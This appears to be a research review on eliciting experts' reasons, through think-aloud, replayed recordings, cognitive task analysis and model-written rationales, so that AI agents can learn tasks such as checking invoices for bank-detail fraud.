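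Twelve architects and interior designers, with two to 19 years of experience, tried the full program and a version with only a live transcript. They rated the full program 1.25 points higher on a six-point scale for keeping track of their design process. When they had to summarize their work as if for a client, eight of the 12 went back through the full program's notes at least selectively, while nobody made real use of the plain transcript. The transcript-only version had no AI features, so it was a weak baseline.

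The prompts did not get people to talk more. Participants spoke at nearly the same rate with both versions. They were told to think aloud in both, so the study can't show whether the program would get anyone to talk without that instruction. In about 15 minutes of work, the average participant saw 75 prompts and answered five.

Notes saved from answered prompts can be misleading to learn from, because the prompt may have supplied the idea. One prompt warned a participant against storing strollers in the pathways. The participant decided to put them in a corner, and the program saved this as a note about design intent, even though the idea had come from the software. Another participant started thinking about load-bearing walls only after a prompt mentioned them.

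If a similar tool asked the clerk whether she was checking for fraud, she might well say yes, and start checking for it if she hadn't been already. Ericsson and Simon likewise argued that, in experiments, a goal someone mentions unprompted is better evidence than a yes to "Did you use X?" A recorder that prompts the expert should at least store each prompt with the answer.

Pinning speech to the pointer also caused trouble. One participant moved the mouse constantly while thinking, and another was distracted by having to keep it in the right place. The clerk's pointer might rest on the back button while she reads an account number elsewhere on the page, and a note pinned to the button would look like a remark about navigation. Aligning speech with the screen by time can also attach a remark to the wrong page, for example if she says "matches" a second after returning to the invoice.

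Some participants in Gmeiner and colleagues' study felt exposed at first, and one doubted that people would talk to their computers in a shared office, or make the effort when alone. The clerk has another reason to keep quiet, because she would be reading suppliers' bank details aloud near colleagues.

### Do agents learn more from narrated recordings?

A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 experiment that compared agents given the same human demonstrations with and without the expert's narration. So there are no numbers showing whether narration helps an agent, or by how much.

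Some agents have learned from narration indirectly. The tutorial videos that Lu and colleagues used often include speech, and the model that wrote a short explanation for each step could use it. But its instructions were to treat speech as "a weak hint for why" and to prefer what it could see whenever the two conflicted. That is reasonable for a tutorial, where the speaker often describes a step before doing it. But for the clerk's fraud check, speech may be the only evidence. The improvement in Lu and colleagues' agent had several possible sources, so it is weak evidence about the effect of narration.

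The usual recording tools are another obstacle. The tool used to collect the AgentNet dataset, described in *OpenCUA* (2025), captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree (a structured description of what is on the screen). *OpenCUA* does not list speech among the recorded data. Annotators add a description of the overall goal, but from that an agent would learn only that the clerk was paying an invoice.

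*DigitalCoach* (2026) contains speech from 72 sessions in which experts taught learners to use complex software. Its 22,752 utterances, 28.1 hours of screen recordings and 39,609 input events are enough to study how people refer to things on a screen. However, people explain much more when they are teaching than they would in ordinary work.

A fair test of whether the clerk's speech helps would train one agent on her action traces alone, a second on the same traces plus her speech, and a third on the traces plus explanations written by a model that never heard her. Without the third agent, any improvement in the second might come from having explanatory text of any kind. Some of the test invoices would need to have changed account numbers.

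The nearest existing comparison used human reviewers. For *Lost in Translation*, Cheng, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) recorded ten designers thinking aloud while they built 3D models, and had ten experts give feedback with and without the recordings. They interviewed the designers about how good the feedback was. The designers' speech included reasons, plans and difficulties that were missing from the geometry and the command log, and it helped the experts fit their feedback to what the designers were trying to do.

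An agent might benefit in the same way, but the experts already knew design and could fill in what a designer left unsaid. Cheng's project summary, *The Missing Context in CAD*, adds that the ten designers were novices. If Ericsson and Simon are right about practice, novices should be able to say more of their reasoning aloud than a clerk who has done the same job for years.

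## Asking the expert why each step was done

A clerk who thinks aloud may open the supplier's record without mentioning fraud, but the company can still ask her why she opened it. Rationale elicitation means asking the expert directly why she took particular steps. Most questions take less than a minute to answer. People can nearly always give a reason, but it isn't always the real one.

### During the task or afterwards

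If the company asks the clerk while she is working, she probably still remembers what she was thinking. But the question interrupts her and, like the prompts in Gmeiner and colleagues' study, can give her an idea she didn't have before. The recording might then show a check she made only because of the question.

Questions asked after the last step can't change how the expert did the task, but she may remember less by then. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed how well people explain their own behavior and named delay as perhaps the main reason explanations become less accurate. They expected later answers to be more stereotyped, because people fill gaps in memory with reasons that usually apply. For a task as short as paying an invoice, it seems best to record without interruption and ask immediately afterwards.

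In *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked people to explain their actions during the task. They recruited 84 people to install a browser extension and shop on Amazon as usual for four weeks, and 51 of them contributed at least one shopping session. The extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing and page changes. After certain actions, it had an 8% chance of showing a pop-up question that depended on the action. Someone who put a product in the cart might be asked why they had chosen it, while someone who scrolled might be asked "What are you looking for?" The researchers collected 604 reasons for 28,904 actions, or about one for every 48.

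Part of the shoppers' pay depended on giving at least two reasons a week, so some may have typed an answer even when they had no real reason to give.

To test whether the reasons were useful, Wang and colleagues had four language models predict a shopper's exact next action from the session so far. The best, GPT-4.1, was right about 22% of the time. Removing the earlier reasons from the input changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model, and two of the four did slightly better without them. But GPT-4.1's score for predicting whether the shopper would click, type or leave fell by more than ten points without the reasons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasons help, but the evidence is mixed. The test was also weak because the cleaned data had only 207 reasons for 5,856 actions, so most steps in the input had no explanation. And predicting a shopper's next click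 is quite different from knowing when to refuse a payment, which an agent that pays invoices needs to do.

### Replaying the recording

The company already has a recording and can play it back to the clerk while she explains what she did. Researchers call this cued retrospective reporting.

van Gog, Paas and colleagues (2005), in *Uncovering the problem-solving process*, compared it with thinking aloud and with plain recall after the task. Their 26 participants looked for faults in electrical circuits in a computer-based task, and each participant used all three methods. The replay showed the original task with the person's eye fixations, mouse movements and keystrokes drawn over it. The researchers then counted how many pieces of information of four kinds each method produced. Metacognitive information, the last kind, means remarks about one's own thinking, such as noticing that one is stuck.

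| Kind of information | Thinking aloud, compared with plain recall | Replay, compared with plain recall |
|---|---|---|
| What the person did | More | More |
| Why | More | No more |
| How | More | More |
| Metacognitive | No more | More |

The replay produced more statements of every kind except reasons, which is disappointing for our purpose. Perhaps a replay mostly reminds people of what it shows, such as a click or a glance, and the reason for the click is not on the screen. The study counted statements without checking whether they were true, so some of the extra reasons people gave while thinking aloud may not have been the real ones.

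There are still good arguments for replay. Van Gog, Brand-Gruwel and colleagues later noted in *Uncovering cognitive processes* (2008) that people often leave things out or make them up when they recall a task unaided, and that thinking aloud is difficult during a demanding task. *Uncovering video-based learning processes* (2026) repeated the three-way comparison with 26 students learning from videos, and a replay showing their gaze produced the most information. Those students were watching, though, and had no clicks of their own to explain.

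A replay would at least show the clerk which click the question is about. Pausing it at the supplier's record and asking about that step would work better than letting her give a running commentary. But the paused page shows a bank account number, and she might infer from it, as a stranger would, that she must have been checking for fraud.

### Plausible reasons that may be wrong

Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people explain their own behavior, they usually judge what would plausibly cause such behavior rather than remember what caused it. On their account, the explanation is right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

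In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

They also cite a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint afterwards, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen a decoy hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had shown to be no help. All of them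 credited the decoy and denied that the real hint had played any part.

Another experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, tested whether people know more about their own reasons than an outsider does. Participants read a file about a woman, rated her on four qualities, and said how much various facts about her had influenced each rating. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such facts would influence a rating. The two groups gave very similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were accurate about ratings of intelligence but inaccurate about the other three qualities. Critics later reanalysed the data and found that participants had some access to their own reasons.

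Nisbett and Wilson propose a stricter standard based on this experiment. An explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. If the clerk says she opened the record "to check for fraud", she has given the reason anyone who knows about invoices would give. If she says she reloads the page because it once showed a paid invoice as unpaid, she is much less likely to have made that up, because an outsider would have no reason to think of it.

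A wrong explanation can do harm. Suppose an expert sorts a list out of habit but, when asked why, says it helps her spot duplicate invoices. The agent would then keep sorting, and the company might wrongly believe it was protected against duplicates.

How often this would happen is unclear. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments can't show how often people misjudge their reasons in ordinary work.

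### Questions that survive the objection

Ericsson and Simon reply that most of these failures come from bad questions. Some studies asked about things that people had never paid attention to, or waited too long to ask. In others, people could answer without consulting their memories. In one such study, the experimenter told people that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why they thought that was. They had not been comparing themselves with the average at the time, so they had no memory of a reason to report.

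They cite memory experiments in which people learned pairs of items faster because earlier lists had contained a linking item. In the earliest studies, researchers asked informal questions at the end, and nobody reported being aware of using the links. Dean and Martin instead showed each item again and asked what had come to mind when it first appeared, and most people reported at least one link. After ten extra rounds of practice, fewer did. So a specific question with a reminder can recover something that a general question misses, but it works less well for a step that has become automatic, as the clerk's glance at the account number may have.

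The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they were paying attention to, what they intended and what they planned, which is what Ericsson and Simon would ask about. "What were you looking at on this page?" is therefore a safer question than "Why did you open this page?" Nisbett and Wilson also expect accurate answers from people who learned an explicit rule and get regular feedback on it, such as car mechanics diagnosing an engine. If a colleague once told the clerk always to compare account numbers, she can probably report that rule correctly.

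She may have more trouble explaining why she approved the payment, because part of the reason is that nothing looked wrong. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people rarely mention that something didn't happen, even when that influenced them.

Counterfactual questions, such as "What would you have done if the account number had changed?", need separate treatment. Ericsson and Simon point out that experts can't answer them from memory of the task, because the imagined event never happened. People's predictions about themselves can also be wrong. Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. But when the researchers described their experiments to new people and asked them to predict their own behavior, everyone said the presence of others would make no difference.

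So the clerk's answer is poor evidence of why she opened the record. But it can still give the agent an instruction for the exception case, which the recording doesn't contain. The company can review the answer as a proposed rule and correct it if it's unsafe. If an account number has changed before, it's better to ask what she did that time, because she can answer from memory.

### Software that asks, and software that accepts corrections

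Programs that learn from demonstrations have asked their users questions for about two decades. Allen, Chambers and colleagues (2007) built PLOW, which learned web tasks from a single demonstration with spoken or typed commentary. They noted that when a person follows a rule such as "if A then B else C", the trace contains only B or C, not the condition A. For the clerk, A is that the account numbers match. PLOW relied on the user to mention such conditions and asked about some of the missing information.

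*Demonstration of PLOW* (Allen, Chambers and colleagues, 2007) reproduces a dialogue in which a user teaches the program PLOW to collect the titles of an author's articles. When she clicks through to the next page of results, PLOW asks when it should stop searching, and she tells it to get thirty. She also highlights one title, and PLOW tries to find the rest. It gets some wrong, so she highlights a second title and it tries again.

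Both exchanges depend on a visible gap or mistake. PLOW couldn't repeat a search without a stopping condition, and the user could see the wrong titles on the screen. The clerk's fraud check might cause neither. A procedure that opens the supplier's record and then approves the payment still runs if the condition for approval is missing, so the program would have no obvious cue to ask for it.

Independent evaluators had 16 people teach PLOW a set of known tasks and then ran the learned procedures on new inputs. PLOW scored 2.82 out of 4. The same people then received ten new problems and could choose among four learning systems. They chose PLOW in more than half of 55 trials, and it had the highest average score. These results measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the questions contributed.

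Toby Li and his collaborators developed a similar idea for phones. *SUGILITE*, by Li, Azaria and Myers, lets a user demonstrate a spoken command in ordinary Android apps when the software can't carry it out. In a later version, described by Li, Mitchell and Myers in *Interactive Task Learning from GUI-Grounded Natural Language Instructions and Demonstrations*, users can clarify in words what they meant by an action on the screen, which resolves a common ambiguity. If the clerk sorts her list and clicks the top invoice, she might mean "the first one" or "the largest one", and these can be different invoices when somebody sorts the list another way.

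One successor starts with the user's description of the task, including any conditions, and then asks her to define whatever it doesn't understand. If the clerk said "pay it if the details match", it could ask what "the details match" means and learn the fraud check from her reply, but she would have to mention the condition first. Looking back on five years of this work in *Demonstration + Natural Language*, Li, Mitchell and Myers credit it with making such agents easier to use and better at generalizing, which is different from finding out why a step exists.

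Toby Li also co-wrote *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for web agents. The system turns a demonstration into a chart of subtasks, each with written instructions for an agent. The user can rearrange the chart, add or delete subtasks, and rewrite the instructions. Twelve people tried it on posting to social media, planning a trip and gathering news about visa rules. Participants were satisfied with the result of their first attempt in 9 of 12 cases with ALLOY, 7 of 12 with an agent that took only written prompts, and 10 of 12 when they built the chart by hand. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance.

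The chart updates while the user demonstrates, but only two of the 12 participants noticed it changing. A company therefore can't count on the clerk to catch a misreading as she works, and should show her the agent's interpretation afterwards. Participants fixed errors after seeing the chart or the results, for example when an agent used the wrong departure information for a trip. But the result of an ordinary payment would not show that the agent had missed a case where it should refuse to pay.

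Li and colleagues acknowledge that ALLOY mainly captures how people carry out actions and misses the context that shows "why those actions are appropriate". Its workflows also don't support conditions or error recovery. They suggest that future systems record speech and gaze, and ask users clarifying questions.

### Three questions for the clerk

Asking about all five steps of the invoice recording would be bearable, but a real job may have hundreds. A simple rule is to ask about a step when

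$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the agent has misunderstood the step, $L$ is the expected loss if it has, and $c$ is the cost of asking. This assumes that the answer will settle the matter, so a question that is likely to get an invented answer is worth less.

For example, suppose the agent will make 1,000 payments, account numbers differ on 1 invoice in 200, and one in ten of those differences is a fraud worth $8,000. Skipping the check would lose $4,000 on average. Even if the agent is 90% sure that opening the supplier's record is a fraud check, the remaining 10% doubt carries an expected loss of $400, far more than a minute of the clerk's time costs, so asking her is worthwhile. The agent may be much less sure why she sorts the list, but the payments go through in any order, so it can ask about that later.

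This rule depends on someone's estimate of $L$, and a check against a rare failure can look worthless to anyone who has never seen the failure. Asking about random steps, as Wang and colleagues did, doesn't require that estimate. With an 8% chance of a question at each step, any given step would have about a 98% chance of being asked about at least once in 50 invoices. But the clerk would have to answer about 20 questions, many of them about steps that don't matter.

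Three questions are probably enough for this one recording. The company would ask them right after the run, pausing the replay at the step each one is about.

| Question | Possible answer | Change to the skill file |
|---|---|---|
| At the supplier's record: "What were you looking at here?" | "The account number, to see if it's the same as on the invoice" | Replace "open the supplier's record" with "compare the account numbers before every payment" |
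| | "Nothing really. The due date used to be there" | Remove the step as a habit, and tell the manager that nobody is checking bank details |
| If she mentions the account number: "What would you do if it had changed?" | "Leave it unpaid and phone them on the number we have" | Add this as the instruction for the exception case |
| | "Email them to ask" | Get a safe procedure from the manager, because the address on the invoice may belong to a fraudster |
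| At the reload: "What happens if you don't do this?" | "It sometimes shows a paid invoice as unpaid" | Mark the reload as a workaround, and remove it once the software's maker confirms the fix |
| | "I don't know, I always do it" | Keep the reload until someone has tested the page without it |

The first question doesn't suggest an answer, because it doesn't mention fraud or account numbers. The company has to save the second question, which does, until she has brought up the account number herself. If she says she was looking at nothing in particular, the company can skip the second question. Her answer about the reload could be honest but out of date, since she may not know that the bug is gone.

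None of the questions is about the PDF. If the expert has forgotten why she saves it, she might say "for the auditors" because that sounds like a good reason. The company can instead ask the finance manager whether anyone ever opens the file.

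## Cognitive task analysis

The three questions for the clerk all start from a step in the recording, so if she once caught a fraudulent invoice, she may never mention it. Cognitive task analysis is a family of structured interview and observation methods for finding the cues, decisions and goals behind skilled work. The interviewer asks about difficult cases, beginners' mistakes and times when something looked wrong, then puts the answers into a form that other people can use. Until recently, these were mostly trainees and the designers of their tools.

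### From preparation to validation

Descriptions of the process vary, but most analyses go through five stages.

1. **Preparation.** The analyst learns the basics of the job from manuals and other documents.
2. **Elicitation.** The analyst interviews experts and may watch them work.
3. **Analysis.** The analyst goes through the transcripts and picks out decisions, cues and strategies.
4. **Representation.** The analyst turns these into a table, checklist or diagram.
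5. **Validation.** Experts check the result, ideally while doing the task.

An analyst who learns the basics beforehand saves the expert's time. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) mentions a study of aerial photograph interpreters in which asking them what limestone is would have made no sense. For the clerk, the analyst would start with the company's payment policy.

Documents leave out a lot, though. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who looked at the buildings downtown to predict when fog would lift. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., planes would not take off until after lunch. The rule was useful, but nobody would put it in an official procedure. Hoffman adds that some of what experts know departs from what they are supposed to do. A clerk who skips the bank-details check for suppliers she trusts may not want to admit this to an interviewer her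 manager sent.

### Going over one incident several times

Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor described the critical decision method in 1989. An interviewer asks an expert about one unusual incident she handled herself, going over it several times and asking for more detail each time. In an invented example, the clerk chooses to discuss an invoice that turned out to be fraudulent.

1. She tells the story from start to finish. "The bank details were different, so I rang them, and it was a scam."
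2. The interviewer writes a timeline and reads it back for her to correct. She adds that a week earlier someone had emailed to say the supplier was changing banks.
3. The interviewer goes through the timeline again and asks what information she used at each point, where she got it and what she did with it. She says she took the phone number from an old contract, because the one on the invoice could have been fake too.
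4. The interviewer changes the facts. What if the supplier had confirmed the new account? She would have asked her manager to approve the change before paying.

Hoffman's protocols include a shorter version, based on the expert's most recent problem, that uses the first three passes.

After the third pass, the agent would have a procedure for the exception case. Most of the questions are about what she noticed and did, and people report these more reliably than the causes of their behavior. Her memory of the incident may be years old, but the company can check parts of the timeline against emails and the history of the supplier's record. Her answers in the fourth pass are predictions, so the company should treat them as proposed rules.

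The method also needs an incident. A clerk who has paid thousands of invoices will have several mismatches to choose from if they occur on 1 in 200 invoices, but she may never have seen one if they occur on 1 in 10,000.

### Applied Cognitive Task Analysis

The US Navy wanted a method that its course designers could learn quickly and use under time pressure. Militello, Hutton and colleagues developed one that consists of three short interviews and a summary table, and described it in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (1997). Militello and Hutton published the method in a journal the following year.

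The first interview produces a task diagram. The expert divides the job into three to six steps and says which require the most skill, and the later interviews concentrate on those. The clerk might mark "deal with unusual invoices" as the skilled step and leave "check the supplier" unmarked, because comparing two numbers is easy. ACTA is designed to find difficult steps, so it could miss a safety check that is easy to do but also easy to leave out. The company could also ask which step would cause the most trouble if a new person skipped it.

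In the second interview, the knowledge audit, the interviewer goes through a list of things experts tend to be good at, such as noticing anomalies, and asks for a real example of each. Two follow-up questions ask which cues and strategies the expert used and why a beginner would find the situation hard. In one example from fire commanders, two firefighters searching a smoke-filled building stop and hold their breath, which on video would look like two people standing still. They are listening for victims, and they hold their breath because beginners sometimes mistake their own breathing for someone else's.

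Part of a knowledge audit with the clerk might go like this. The questions adapt ACTA's probes to her job, and her answers are again invented.

| Probe | Question | Possible answer | Why a new clerk would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | "Can you remember an invoice where something was off?" | "The account number had changed. It was a scam" | The rest of the invoice looked genuine |
| Noticing | "What do you look at that a new person wouldn't?" | "The last four digits of the account" | The numbers nearly always match |
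| Past and future | "Have you ever seen trouble coming?" | "If someone emails about a new bank, I watch the next invoice" | The email and the invoice arrive separately |
| Equipment | "Has the software ever misled you?" | "It showed a paid invoice as unpaid, so I reload" | New people believe the screen |
| Job smarts | "Do you have ways of working faster or better?" | "I do the big ones first" | Missing this does no harm |

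The interviewer doesn't have to suspect that bank details matter, because none of these questions mentions them. A why-question about a recorded step doesn't have to mention them either, but someone first has to pick the right step. The anomalies probe covers things that should have happened but didn't, which people rarely bring up unprompted. The last answer helps by identifying sorting as a personal preference.

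Saving the PDF doesn't come up because the audit relies on memorable examples, and a dull step whose reason the clerk has forgotten doesn't provide one. The clerk could also answer the anomalies question with a duplicate invoice and never mention the fraud, so the interviewer should ask for more than one example.

In the third interview, the expert works through a challenging scenario. For each major event, the interviewer asks what she would do, how she sees the situation, which cues she is relying on and what mistakes a beginner might make. Militello and colleagues were surprised to find that realism mattered little, so a printed invoice with a changed account number would probably be enough. Giving the same invoice to several clerks would show where they disagree. But designing a new scenario requires knowing something about what makes the job difficult, so the company should do the audit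 first.

The analyst then combines the interviews in a cognitive demands table, with columns for the difficult element, why it is difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies experts use. One row for the clerk might cover telling a real change of bank details from a fraudulent one. The common error would be to confirm the change by replying to an email, and the strategy would be to phone a number already on file. A skill file needs much the same information. The columns can be changed, so the company could add one for what to do when a check fails.

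Militello and colleagues tested ACTA by teaching it to graduate students with little or no interviewing experience, in workshops totaling about eight hours. The students then interviewed fire commanders or naval electronic warfare technicians. The developers report that students consistently obtained knowledge based on experience and wrote accurate, important training materials. Some Navy instructors had been skeptical, fearing that writing expertise down would produce a list of procedures without the skill. That worry is also reasonable for skill files.

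### Where the 70% figure comes from

Advocates of cognitive task analysis often say that experts leave out most of their decisions when they explain a job. For complex tasks, Yates, Feldon and Clark put the share omitted at "about 70%" in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*. Much of the evidence comes from small studies of surgeons.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching colonoscopy to junior doctors. The surgeons were told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An analyst later interviewed the surgeons and used their answers to make one list of 26 essential steps and another of decision points. The analyst then checked which items each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

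| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained well enough to show how | Decision points mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The surgeons left out 57% to 75% of the decision points, about 65% on average. These percentages are approximate because the paper gives the number of decision points as 14 in the text and 16 in the appendix.

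How omissions were counted matters more. An "omission" is anything on the pooled list that a surgeon didn't mention during a single procedure. The list includes deciding whether the patient has a cancer that nearly blocks the colon and whether to give a particular drug. A surgeon whose patient had no such problem had little reason to talk about it, and Sullivan and colleagues accept that a harder case might have prompted surgeons to say more. Some of the gap may therefore come from uneventful procedures, as with the clerk's matching account numbers, rather than from knowledge the surgeons couldn't put into words. The study also had only one analyst and no independent list of the right decisions.

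*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covers cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the neck. Three experts taught it on video, and the researchers interviewed three more surgeons to help build a reference list of 46 steps. On average, the teachers omitted 73% of the decision steps, but the list had only five of these, so that is about 11 omissions out of a possible 15.

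*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe a complex procedure. Surgeons who simply recalled it left out almost 70% of the information a novice would need. This figure covers all the necessary information, so the share of decisions they left out may differ.

These studies make it quite plausible that skilled people leave out many decisions even when they try to be complete, but they don't give a rate for office work. All three are about surgery, the first two had three teachers each, and Clark and Sullivan worked together on at least two of them. The clerk makes perhaps two decisions per invoice, so we couldn't predict from an average rate whether she would mention the fraud check.

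The 2014 study also found that experts in interviews described an average of 44% of the 46 steps without prompting and 66% when prompted with structured questions. Even with prompting, the average expert missed about a third of the steps.

### Several experts, and better training

One way to fill the remaining gaps is to ask more experts. Sullivan and colleagues say that research in other fields recommends two to five, though they don't know whether this is enough for surgery.

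*Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* gives some idea of what extra experts contribute. It analyzes how to place a catheter in a large vein in the neck. The researchers began with published descriptions and one interview, surveyed 13 more people, and had three experts check the result during a simulated procedure. The final list had 29 steps and 39 decision points. The survey added no new steps but supplied most of the decision points. This could be because it included more people, but it may also have asked different questions from the interview.

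Still, one would expect roughly this in the clerk's office. Everyone there would describe the same clicks, but a colleague who has dealt with a different kind of fraud might add a check that the first clerk has never needed. The company would then have to decide whether the agent should do both checks, since a list pooled from several clerks can also include their habits.

Training based on cognitive task analysis seems to work well for people. A 2013 meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon found an average advantage of about 0.87 standard deviations, though this varied widely between methods and settings. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee would do better than about 80% of the comparison group.

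Some of that advantage may have come from better lessons. Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that earlier studies did not separate the source of the content from decisions about how to teach it. These results are also for human learners, so they don't show how much an agent would gain from reading the same material.

### GPT-4o against interviewed tutors

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared knowledge from expert interviews with knowledge that a model inferred from experts' behavior. The study used 700 mathematics tutoring conversations that another group published in 2024. Each conversation ends with a mistake by a child in first to fifth grade, followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given.

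The earlier group had also used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors, and developed a framework with three steps. The tutor works out what type of error the child made, chooses a strategy, and identifies the intention behind the strategy. Each step has a list of options, such as the roughly ten strategies that include "encourage the student".

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. It produced a list of about eight steps. The second was to acknowledge the student's effort, and the last was to end with encouragement. They also tried one version in which GPT-4o was given no conversations and another in which it was limited to three steps.

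In the first study, GPT-4o used each set of guidance to reply to 122 new mistakes, then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Any guidance raised the average score compared with none. The interview framework raised it by 0.47 points and the steps inferred from conversations by 0.72, a significant difference of about 0.25. Replies based on the inferred steps also scored higher than the experts' own replies. Limiting GPT-4o to three steps lowered the score slightly.

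The participants in the second study had never tutored mathematics. After exclusions, each of the five groups had 85 to 99 people. Each participant read their group's guidance and some worked examples, then replied to five mistakes. This time the score was the average for usefulness and caring, and the table shows how far each group fell short of the experts.

| Guidance | Gap to the experts, in points |
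|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | 0.48 |
| Inferred from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Framework from expert interviews | 0.43 |
| Inferred from conversations, any number of steps | −0.09 |

The last group did significantly better than all the others. Cho and colleagues interpret this as support for the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell.

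The separate scores suggest a more modest reading. Compared with the interview framework, the inferred steps mainly made replies more caring, by 0.45 points in the first study and 0.82 in the second, and the differences in usefulness were not statistically significant in either. About 60% of the novices' replies with the inferred steps began with something like "Great job" or "Good try". Expert tutors surely know that they encourage children. The interview framework listed encouragement among many options, while GPT-4o made it an instruction a beginner could follow immediately. So the format of the guidance may explain much of the result.

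In the main analysis, GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall with general tutoring tips from two university websites as with the inferred steps. But the inferred steps produced more useful replies, by 0.4 and 0.6 points, so the conversations contributed something specific to mathematics.

GPT-4o was the main scorer and also scored its own replies. Cho and colleagues got similar results when they used Grok 4 Fast as the scorer and when they repeated the first study with newer Claude models. They also had eight experienced tutors rate 40 replies. The rank correlation between the tutors' ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. Cho and colleagues did not measure whether children learned more.

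The experiment didn't test safety checks. Every tutoring conversation contains a mistake and an expert's response to it, as if all 320 of the clerk's recordings showed a wrong account number. The tutoring data is therefore a favorable case for inferring reasons from behavior, and interviews may do better where the important events are rare.

### Interviews and work records as material for agents

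*KUPAS MASTER* (2026) describes a commercial platform that combines the two sources. Shanghai Kupas Technology, which makes the platform, wrote the paper with Tongji University. The platform takes in interviews, manuals, case files and other records, and divides each case into context, cues, judgment, action, boundaries and outcome. It then produces rules, constraints, best practices, examples of failures, unusual cases and skills that an agent can call.

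Several of its design rules would help with the clerk's recording. The platform treats a repeated action as evidence of a habit, but repetition alone does not make the action a requirement. It labels reasons proposed by a model separately from those the practitioner gave, and marks missing reasons as missing. When it shortens a rule, it should keep the exceptions. For example, it should not shorten "Pay if the account numbers match, unless the supplier has just reported a fraud" to "Pay if the account numbers match."

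The company tested the platform on 177 questions based on material from 20 practitioners in fields such as accounting, healthcare and workplace injury mediation. A model alone scored 70.6 out of 100, a model that could search the original records scored 79.8, and the full platform scored 89.6. The platform beat both on 176 of the questions. It took an average of 57 seconds per answer, compared with 16 for the model alone.

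A language model did the scoring, using a rubric that rewards qualities such as actionable output and the use of tools and skills. Removing the tool-and-skill category hardly changed the gap between the platform and plain search, which stayed at about 9.3 points. The questions were requests for professional advice, so the scores don't measure whether an agent would stop a bad payment. The comparison also can't separate the value of the interviews from that of the other files.

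In the records the company examined, people had verified only nine of the 818 candidate rules and other items in completed automatic reviews, and another 331 were waiting for human review. If a model had misunderstood the clerk's explanation of the fraud check, the mistake could easily be among the items still waiting.

### The cost of an analysis

Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours. They cite a general figure of 30 to 35 hours of work per hour of expertise, even for trained analysts. Larger projects take much longer. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends interviewing experts, typically more than 15, and allows three to six months for this stage. ACTA is much quicker, since its designers chose the knowledge audit questions to fit a one-hour interview.

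In the earlier example, skipping the fraud check would cost the company an average of $4,000 over 1,000 payments. A 30-hour analysis at $50 an hour would cost $1,500. If this check were the only thing at stake, the analysis would have to raise the chance of finding it by about 38 percentage points to pay for itself. That would be hard if three short questions had already been tried. A shorter audit, or a full analysis of a job with more expensive failures, would be easier to justify.

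Having a model conduct the interviews would save analysts' time, though not the experts'. Militello and colleagues asked in 1997 whether parts of the process could be automated. Cho and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Zuin and colleagues and by Kuks and colleagues, in which language models question employees to collect knowledge spread across an organization. No published study seems to have compared a model with a trained interviewer questioning the same experts about the same task.

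A model can follow the lists of probes easily enough. Choosing which answers to pursue without suggesting ideas to the expert, as a direct question about account numbers could, is harder. Asking the clerk to describe a time when an invoice looked wrong is safer, because she would have to invent a whole incident to give a false answer, and the company could look for the invoice.

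## Reasons written by a model from the recording

Every method so far takes some of the expert's time. Much of the research on computer-use agents avoids this by having a model look at the recording and write, for each step, a thought that might have led the person to take it. *OpenCUA* puts the cost of this at about 60 cents per task for the AgentNet dataset. At that rate, the $1,500 cost of a 30-hour interview study of the clerk would cover 2,500 of her recordings.

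Agents trained on model-written reasons do better on benchmarks. But all the model's information about the clerk comes from the recording, so it can only supply a reason that people in her position usually have.

### Writing a thought for each step

In *OpenCUA*'s pipeline, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, does three jobs. As the generator, it receives the goal, the earlier actions, the screenshots and the recorded action. A red marker shows where the person clicked, and the model also receives an enlarged view of that spot. It then writes a description of the screen, a thought that covers the plan and any earlier mistakes, and a one-line statement of the action. As the reflector, it compares the screens before and after the step and checks whether the action, the thought and the screens agree. As the summarizer, it makes the annotator's vague goal more precise and scores the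 recording for qualities such as efficiency.

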